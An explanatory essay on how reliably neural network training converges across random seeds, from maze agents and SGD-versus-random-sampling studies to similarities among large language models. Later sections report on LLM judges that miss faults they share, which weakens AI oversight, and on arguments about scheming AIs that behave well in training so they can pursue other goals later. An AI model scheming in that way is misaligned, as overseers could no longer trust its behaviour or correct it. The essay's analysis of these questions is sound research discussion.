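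*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports less stable training. Of eight language models that differed only in starting weights and data order, five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Studies that keep only successful runs can therefore make training look more repeatable than it is.

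These models are small by current standards, and benchmark questions don't distinguish between two rules as cleanly as HANS or the parentheses task does. The results are good evidence that pretraining follows a similar general course across runs, but they leave open whether larger models trained from different seeds would follow the same rules in unusual situations.

### Goals across seeds

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's surroundings change and it competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend. A standard example is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*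 (2022) found the same wrong goal. The error was rarer when the coin's position varied more during training.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied how the goals agents learn vary with the random seed, using more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. The agents earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. At test time, the maze contained two objects that each resembled the line in one way, such as a yellow gem and a red line. The seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes.

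Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested which of two objects in a maze each of 100 agents preferred, after training them with textured backgrounds. Agents stepped on one object by accident on the way to the other about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many went for the line and others for the gem. Most still moved through the maze efficiently, so the difference was in which object they pursued.

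The way agents receive color partly explains this behavior. They receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line and goes for the yellow gem. With black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

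In a larger experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Some behaved in ways that no other agent did. For example, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, training ten agents gives about a 2% chance of seeing one.

These agents have goals only in a limited sense, and a preference for one color channel over another is much simpler than anything we would call a value. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also point out that real images rarely contain pure colors. Still, the experiment shows that the same training procedure can produce equally competent agents that pursue different objects.

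### When the seed matters

Repeated runs usually have similar accuracy on familiar inputs and pass through similar stages of training. They also share many errors, including some on unfamiliar inputs. They differ in their answers to borderline inputs and, in some tasks, in which rule they learn when more than one fits the training data equally well.

Most of these results could be explained if the seed matters when two rules are about equally easy to learn. With the textured backgrounds, most agents reached the same wrong preference for yellow, perhaps because the backgrounds made the red channel more useful. With black backgrounds, the red and green channels were closer to equal and the agents split. This fits Bürgin and colleagues' account of networks whose neurons have fixed roles.

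Researchers can sometimes predict how a network will go wrong. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes models of physical systems whose outputs drifted from the intended distribution of a physical quantity. The paper predicts the distorted distribution, and the prediction stayed close to the models' behavior across three training seeds.

The results also count against the uniform version of the random-program picture. There are 2^1000 ways to label the 1,000 unfamiliar parenthesis strings, yet the 270 networks fell mostly into three groups. A version that favors simple functions could produce this pattern, including the near-ties. To predict a single run, it would need the right odds for each rule, and in a near-tie even those would leave the outcome uncertain.

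## Trained networks compared with randomly sampled weights

Calculating the odds of each rule under a volume-weighted random draw requires knowing how much of the weight space each function takes up. Researchers have estimated this for small networks by drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that fit the training data. They then compare these with networks trained by gradient descent on the same data. The two kinds of network are very similar in some experiments and very different in others, and the amount of training data seems to explain much of this variation.

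### Which functions random weights produce

Randomly sampled weights produce some functions far more often than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

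The team sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), which is 1.1% for the most common function, 0.56% for the second and 0.011% for the hundredth. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could check that. By this formula, two untrained networks with independently drawn weights compute the same function about once in 4,800 pairs, compared with once in 3 × 10³⁸ pairs if all functions were equally likely.

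The common functions were also simple. The researchers measured complexity by how well a function's list of 128 answers can be compressed, and every function with a high probability had low complexity. They explain this with a result from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of program length halves the upper bound on the probability. The length-weighted version of the random-program picture follows the same rule, so a volume-weighted draw could behave roughly like a length-weighted one even though nothing in training measures program length. But the formula gives only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare. The formula also describes only the form a bias must take if there is one, and doesn't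 prove that a given network has one.

### Comparing gradient descent with a random draw

Valle-Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the weights that fit the data roughly evenly. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They used the following procedure:

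1. Take 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Treat a network's list of 100 test answers as its function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.
2. Train the network from a new random start until it gets every training image right, and record its function. Repeat this a million times. The share of runs that end at f estimates the probability that SGD reaches f.
3. Estimate how often f appears among random weight settings that fit the 10,000 training labels.

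Direct sampling won't work for the third step, because random weights would practically never get 10,000 labels right. The team used a Gaussian process instead. Each output of a randomly weighted network is a sum of many small contributions, so when the layers are very wide, the outputs on any fixed set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). Its correlations can be calculated from the images and the network's design, without drawing any weights. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs given the training labels. The team drew a million samples from this distribution and labeled each output "odd" or "even" by its sign.

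The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability in both. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which together held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the random draw's. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draw. The probabilities of individual functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but a tenfold error would matter a lot for predicting a particular run.

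The agreement also appeared, though it was usually less close, for networks that classified images of clothing, for a network trained on film reviews, and with several other optimizers. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The reliability of these results depends on how well the Gaussian process approximates real networks, since it is exact only for infinitely wide ones. It also assumes that the network's design fixes the similarity between two images, so it can't represent a network that learns new features. The main experiment treated the labels as numbers to predict, +1 and −1. With cross-entropy loss, which is more common for classifiers, the team needed a second approximation, and the match between trained and sampled networks was looser. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and others that sampled finite-width networks and found larger differences.

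The match also got much worse when the team randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that turned up in both samples then accounted for 99.3% of the random draw's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the random draw. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two samples agree only when some functions take up so much more volume than others that the details of the optimizer hardly matter.

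### Guess and check

When the training set is very small, networks that fit it can be found by sampling weights directly, without an approximation. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, a method known as guess and check. Their training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The method is limited to such small sets because, if random weights gave random answers, 16 images would take about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 guesses and 100 images about 10³⁰. Guess and check did about as well on new images as SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because solutions that generalize well take up more volume in weight space, and that the optimizer matters little.

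Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as a network classifies its training images correctly, and learning practically stops. The boundary between the classes then stays close to the training images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of a ReLU network's outputs but not its classifications.

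Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess and check classified 82.8% correctly. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fit the data perfectly, it improved almost all of them. So in this setting, SGD finds functions that do well even though they take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

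The difference in accuracy also matters for convergence. Two classifiers that are each 96.3% accurate must agree on at least 92.6% of the images, while two that are each 82.8% accurate are guaranteed to agree on only 65.6%. With so little data, if SGD behaved like a volume-weighted draw, we would therefore expect less agreement between runs than it actually gives.

Wider networks did better with SGD, while guess and check did about equally well at almost every width. Extra depth hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or made no difference, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

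### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues studied networks too large for guess and check by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. Their method, which comes from statistical physics, moves through these settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It records the training and test accuracy at each step and adds a penalty to that combination of accuracies, making it less likely to return to combinations it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the sizes of the penalties show how many settings have each combination. The team used these counts to calculate the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data perfectly.

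The results for the smallest network, in ten-class tasks, were:

| Training images | Digits, random draw | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random draw | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the data grew, gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank from about 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. In a deeper network trained on digits, however, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The test accuracies of the randomly drawn networks that fit the data also became more similar with more data.

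Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and others, who used much more data and found that the typical network that fit the data often did as well as a carefully trained one, or better. In one of their examples, the typical networks' advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study of a small task, found that networks trained with Adam did much worse on new data than typical networks with the same training loss. Pakman and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but 600 images is still a small training set, and a gap of 9 to 13 points is far from zero.

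### Proofs about typical networks that fit the data

Why should a random network that fits the data do well on anything else? Suppose that random weights compute the correct function with probability p. All of these networks fit the training data, so at least a share p of all weight settings does. Now consider the bad networks, which are wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs. Each has a chance below (1 − ε)ⁿ of getting n independent training examples right. On average over training sets, bad networks therefore make up at most

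(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

of the networks that fit. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε is 5%, then with 6,000 examples this share is below 10⁻³³. With fewer than about 4,500 examples, the argument guarantees nothing.

The number of examples needed depends on how small p gets in a large network. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) covers the case in which a much narrower network, the "teacher," computes the correct function. A network with W neurons per layer computes the same function if w neurons in each layer copy the teacher and ignore the other neurons. This fixes about w × W weights per layer and leaves the others free. With w = 5 and W = 1,000, it fixes 5,000 of the million weights in each layer. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the number of weights that have to be fixed, not with the full size of the network.

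The earlier argument for deep networks assumes that weights take a limited set of values, because a continuous weight has no chance of being exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends it to continuous weights by showing that a region of weights around each copy of the small network gives nearly the same function. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the guaranteed error is roughly proportional to w·d·W·D/n. The result also allows some training labels to be wrong, but the guarantee weakens as the number of wrong labels grows.

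If two typical networks each have an error of at most ε, they disagree on at most 2ε of inputs like the training data. Two such networks drawn at random, without an optimizer, would therefore mostly agree on these inputs. The proofs don't cover other kinds of input.

The guarantee also weakens as the network gets wider, because the error bound contains W. Guess and check itself can get worse with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves this for matrix factorization, where a network made of multiplied matrices learns a table of numbers from partial information. As the network widens, guess and check becomes no better than chance, while gradient descent does better. In the same setting, guess and check improves with depth, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers with very little data.

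### Rare solutions that training prefers

Training may not reach typical solutions. Baldassi and colleagues have argued this for toy networks with weights of +1 or −1. Most solutions in these networks are isolated, meaning that changing a few weights ruins the fit, and learning algorithms have great trouble finding them. Practical algorithms tend to end up in rare regions where solutions cluster. If a network had 10³⁰ isolated solutions and 10²⁰ clustered ones, a random draw would pick a clustered one about once in ten billion tries, while training might do so nearly every time.

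*Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) extends the idea to larger networks. It reports that local entropy, a measure of how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution, is a good predictor of performance on new data in both shallow and deep networks. This is compatible with a looser volume hypothesis, in which training favors large regions of good solutions, but not with one in which training is equally likely to reach any solution. However, the toy networks are very simple, and in the larger binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, typical solutions did get closer to the trained ones as the amount of data grew.

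The choice of optimizer has some effect even when trained networks match randomly sampled ones well. In the odd-or-even task, Mingard and colleagues found that Adam's average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold undid part of the increase. Adam's probabilities for individual functions were close to those of Adagrad, a related optimizer, but differed noticeably from those of two others. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) also reports that SGD settles in larger low-loss regions than gradient descent with no noise or with noise that is equally strong in all directions. These effects matter for getting the best classifier, but they are small compared with the gap between a classifier with 2% error and a random function with 50% error.

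### The volume around one trained network

Nobody can list all the functions a language model could compute, but one can estimate how much of the weight space behaves like a particular trained model. Scherlis and Belrose do this by starting at the trained weights, moving in a random direction, and measuring how far they can go before the model's predictions change by more than a small amount (0.01 nats of KL divergence). They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the region, which gave their figure of one in 10^(360 million) for the language model with 31 million weights.

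The estimate is probably much too low. In n dimensions, a direction of length r contributes rⁿ to the volume. With n = 31 million, a direction that is just 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. Almost all of the volume therefore lies in rare long directions that a random sample misses. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the optimizer's own records suggest the loss is flat, but they say it remains unclear how close they get. Their figure works out to about 39 bits of information per weight, although 16 bits per weight are usually enough to run such a model. Either the true region is far larger or the weights moved a very long way from their starting distribution. (Reordered copies of the model add volume too, but very little on this scale. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1,166 orderings.)

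Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and a "poisoned" one that also learned to do badly on certain held-out images. The poisoned network had a smaller volume, as one would expect if functions that generalize badly take up less space. Volume also shrank during training as the networks learned more. These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis but don't test it, because they don't show how often training reaches each region. Scherlis and Belrose propose instead measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given final behavior, which would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces that behavior.

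### What agreement between runs can rule out

The chance that two independent runs end at the same function is the sum of P(f)² over all functions f, where P(f) is the probability that training ends at f. In the digit experiment, 2¹⁰⁰ functions fit the training data. If they were all equally likely, two runs would match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and would typically agree on about half of the 100 test images. If instead ten functions had a probability of 9% each and the remaining 10% were spread thinly over the others, two runs would match with probability 10 × 0.09² = 8.1%. A single exact match would favor the concentrated distribution over the uniform one by a factor of about 10²⁹.

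Both distributions describe a random draw, and in the digit experiment the volume-weighted draw was highly concentrated on a few functions. If 30 functions hold 90% of its probability, two independent draws give the same function at least 0.9²/30 = 2.7% of the time. So agreement between trained networks is not by itself evidence against the volume-weighted draw.

Testing a particular sampler requires comparing trained networks with networks drawn from it. Suppose training reaches function A 90% of the time, while random weights that fit the data compute A 30% of the time and each of seven other functions 10% of the time. Two trained networks then match at least 81% of the time, two random networks 16% of the time, and a trained and a random network 27% to 28% of the time. All three rates would be practically zero under the uniform draw. Only the gap between the rate for two trained networks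 and the other two rates shows that training adds something to the volume-weighted draw.

Trained networks can do better or worse on new images than randomly sampled networks that fit the same training data. With 16 training images and clean labels, the trained networks did much better. With 10,000 images and a fifth of the labels randomized, they did worse, and most of their probability was on functions that never appeared in the random sample.

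The chance of an exact match also depends on how many inputs one checks. If two runs give identical answers on all of 100 images 3% of the time, and the images behave independently, the runs agree on a single image about 96.5% of the time. On 1,000 images, they would still agree on about 965, but the probability of an exact match would be only about 10⁻¹⁵. For networks of any practical size, the share of answers on which two runs agree is therefore a better measure of convergence than the chance that they compute the same function.

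## Similarities among large language models from different developers

Training a large language model costs too much for researchers to repeat it many times with different seeds, so they usually compare finished models from different companies. These are not independent runs. Most developers pretrain on much the same public web text, and some also train on answers that other companies' models wrote, either deliberately or because such answers are now common on the web. Developers also use similar methods to turn pretrained models into assistants, and many start from weights that another company has published. Agreement between two models could therefore come from copying, shared data or a tendency of training to converge. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it may come from a developer's deliberate choice rather than chance.

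### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

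Some of this similarity comes from shared developers and architectures. On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, as did models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

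Random picking is also a weak baseline, because the wrong options in a test are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one of three wrong answers attracts 75% of all errors and the other two attract 12.5% each. When both were wrong, two models whose errors were otherwise independent would choose the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. If a misconception is common on the web, any model that predicts web text well is likely to learn it.

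When models tend to choose the same wrong answers, a group of them can do no better than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Agreement on wrong answers can also vary widely across questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected from random picking, to 100%.

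### One model judging another

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, and shared mistakes distort the grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a similarity measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. If two models agree on 62.5% of questions and chance would give 41.3%, κ is (0.625 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.36. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between the same two options don't count as disagreeing completely.

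Nine judge models graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After a correction for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). A judge that shares a model's mistake will usually mark that mistake as correct.

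Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The researchers worry that as people rely more on AI systems to check others, the checkers will miss the same faults.

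### Similar answers to open questions

Models from different developers often give similar answers even to open-ended requests, which leave more room for variation than multiple-choice tests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination by model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

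Jiang and colleagues gave only a loose baseline for similarity, pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter one, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range for different models may show little more than that the models answered the same question in a similar style.

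The models mostly compared time to a river, which appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that time is one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The models may be reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. However, Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from Wenger and Kenett that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

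The concentration also depends on the request. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. That share fell to about 35% for requests for startling imagery or for something other than the usual answer.

### Stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that models' preferences converge too. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x a utility, a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to fit the model's choices:

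P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. Pairs of more capable models had more similar lists of utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason.

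Part of the trend could come from measurement noise. Suppose all models had the same underlying ranking, but the measured utilities correlated with it at 0.5 for small models and 0.9 for large ones. With independent noise, two small models would correlate with each other at 0.25 and two large ones at 0.81, even though all of them had the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models choose more consistently.

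Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are stable enough to count as values. They took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and the same 30 alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model setups passed this test in 59.5% of cases, and the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than a smaller one. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction. It also measures coherence within a model, not agreement between models. But if a ranking doesn't predict a model's choices between slightly altered outcomes, similar rankings are weaker evidence of similar values. *Randomness, Not Representation*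 (2025) likewise reports that leading models' measured preferences change with how a question is presented.

Some measures can't distinguish convergence among models from similarities that people share too. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the decisions of ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. But the models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the average of 47 people, so the result is weak evidence that models are especially alike.

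Differences between models are clearer when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that made them put one value ahead of another, and found that model families had systematically different priorities. Where the models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, which the paper attributes to contradictions and gaps in the rules. So the models seem to diverge most where their training gives the least guidance, as repeated runs of smaller networks do.

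Newer measurements are mixed:

- *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports on six models that each went through nine runs of modifying themselves. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in most runs of every model, but other values were specific to some models. For example, one Claude model never named safety as a value, though it treated safety as a working rule.
- *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found correlations near zero between the preferences of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, in simulated choices of places and products. That is hard to square with steady convergence as models grow.
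- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values became more tightly clustered in successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Training the models to follow instructions also moved their values, in a direction that varied from model to model.
- Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models, which score answers during training. Their values differed according to the pretrained model from which each one started.

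### What shared data would explain

Pretraining pushes a language model to match the probabilities of words in its training text. Two models that matched them perfectly would give identical probabilities on that text, whatever their weights and however they were trained. So if developers use similar text, better models should give more similar answers. That would explain why models' errors, and perhaps their preferences, become more alike as capability increases, and why the river is popular. Later training adds to the effect, since companies generally want assistants that are honest, polite and helpful.

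Such agreement still helps predict how the next model trained on similar data will behave. But it is weak evidence about how training chooses among programs that fit the data equally well. Testing that requires questions that the data leave open, and nobody has a list of them for a model trained on trillions of words. Controlled comparisons suggest that the data leave a lot open. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models on the same text with different seeds, and the models' agreement on individual test answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

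### Traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, provides evidence of difference that doesn't depend on comparing answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
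3. Train a "student" model on these numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student have the same or closely matched starting weights. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to produce some number also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated words. Those accidental links would be the same in two copies of a model but could differ between models initialized separately.

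If two models were identical except for the order of their neurons, training on the same numbers would change their behavior in the same way, and a preference for cats should pass from one to the other through those numbers. The preference does not pass between separately trained models, which suggests that they differ in more than neuron order, even though Jha and colleagues could translate between the embeddings of separate models. But unrelated models usually also differ in design and data, so the random seed may not be the only cause.

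A failed transfer is also weaker evidence than it appears, because transfer often fails even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depends on how many directions in each weight matrix LoRA training can change. It weakened with too few or too many, and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. They never saw it in Llama 3.1. Transfer also depended on the model's opening instructions. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training.

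### Personality and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it generated itself, so an early accident can influence what it practices later. *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, reports that an OpenAI developer who uses the name Roon on X said in a video there that a model's personality can shift with every training run even if the data stay the same. Roon also reportedly said that recreating a personality is nearly impossible even within a single run. This is a secondhand account of one employee's view, without measurements. It is good reason to think that variation between runs is a practical problem at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how large the variation is or whether it goes beyond tone.

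A simple model shows how such variation could arise. Suppose joking and formal answers earn the same reward. Put one ball for each style in a bag, draw a ball to choose the style of the next answer, then return it with another ball of the same kind. After many answers, the share of joking answers settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If one style earned more balls per answer, it would come to dominate in every run.

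Real methods dampen the first effect by comparing each reward with the average. Still, the model suggests that reinforcement learning should give similar results where the reward clearly favors one behavior, and varied results where it hardly distinguishes between several behaviors. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents behaved much like this when they split between red and green lines. A direct test on a large model would be to start several reinforcement-learning runs from the same pretrained weights and change only the seed.

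## Whether convergence makes learned goals predictable

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous and people who doubt it both cite the evidence on convergence. They disagree less about the experiments than about what the results imply about the goals AI systems learn.

### The dispute over random sampling

Bensinger's essay for MIRI compares the products of current machine learning to randomly sampled plans. In response to a draft, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope objected that SGD is nothing like sampling at random from all low-loss weights. He cited Baldassi and colleagues' toy networks, where training ends in rare clusters of solutions that a random draw would almost never hit. One commenter replied that a draw favoring clusters is still random, just weighted differently. Another replied that SGD and random sampling produce much the same functions, as Mingard and colleagues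 found. These replies are in tension, because the first allows that training departs from uniform sampling of low-loss weights and the second plays down that difference.

Pope answered that one can describe any training method as a random draw under some weighting, so this description doesn't show that training is dangerous. To reach Bensinger's conclusion, one would have to say which weighting training uses and how it differs from the weighting behind human learning. Weighting plans by their length in a formal language is at least specific, but Pope saw no reason to think it fits SGD, or fits SGD better than it fits people.

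Another commenter thought the difference in weightings was enough, because an arbitrary weighting would be unlikely to produce plans like ours. Pope pointed out that people's ways of learning also differ, without making their values alien to one another. A third commenter suggested a better wording, that biology and culture have shaped the distribution from which people draw their plans, and that networks without that history will draw from a very different one. This is more useful than "random" because it specifies a difference that researchers could look for. Pope's best reply is that networks learn from human writing and so pick up some human habits of thought. Agreement between networks can't show how many, since two networks could agree and both lack the same human trait.

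Bensinger's essay anticipates the point about human writing, arguing that a system doesn't have to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds. The analogy is imperfect because a language model acts by producing the text it predicts, while a weather model doesn't produce weather. Still, good imitation on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee a humanlike process underneath.

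### Counting possible goals

In a report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related argument based on the number of possible goals. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue something else later. According to this argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, while other systems need fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

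Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning implies that networks can't generalize. Their example is adding two numbers below 10,000, which has 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. If every function that fits the 992 training questions were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each remaining question right. Networks trained on the problem did generalize to new questions.

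Networks that fit their training data but generalize badly do exist, and some lie close to the path of ordinary training. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded classifiers for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but under 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy.

This defeats any counting argument that gives all functions equal weight. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies on a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this version fails for the same reason. But the parallel with memorizing is weaker than they suggest. A network that has only memorized its training data fails on new examples, whereas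 a capable schemer would do well on them as part of its plan. So networks' success on new data is strong evidence against memorizing but much weaker evidence against scheming.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal beyond its behavior. They discuss a frog that snaps at flies. As long as the small black dots it meets are flies, they see no further fact about whether it really aims at flies or at small black dots. On this view, which they call goal reductionism, one can predict an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data. They concede that the data may contain contradictory patterns, and that it is an open question which of them the AI will follow in unfamiliar situations.

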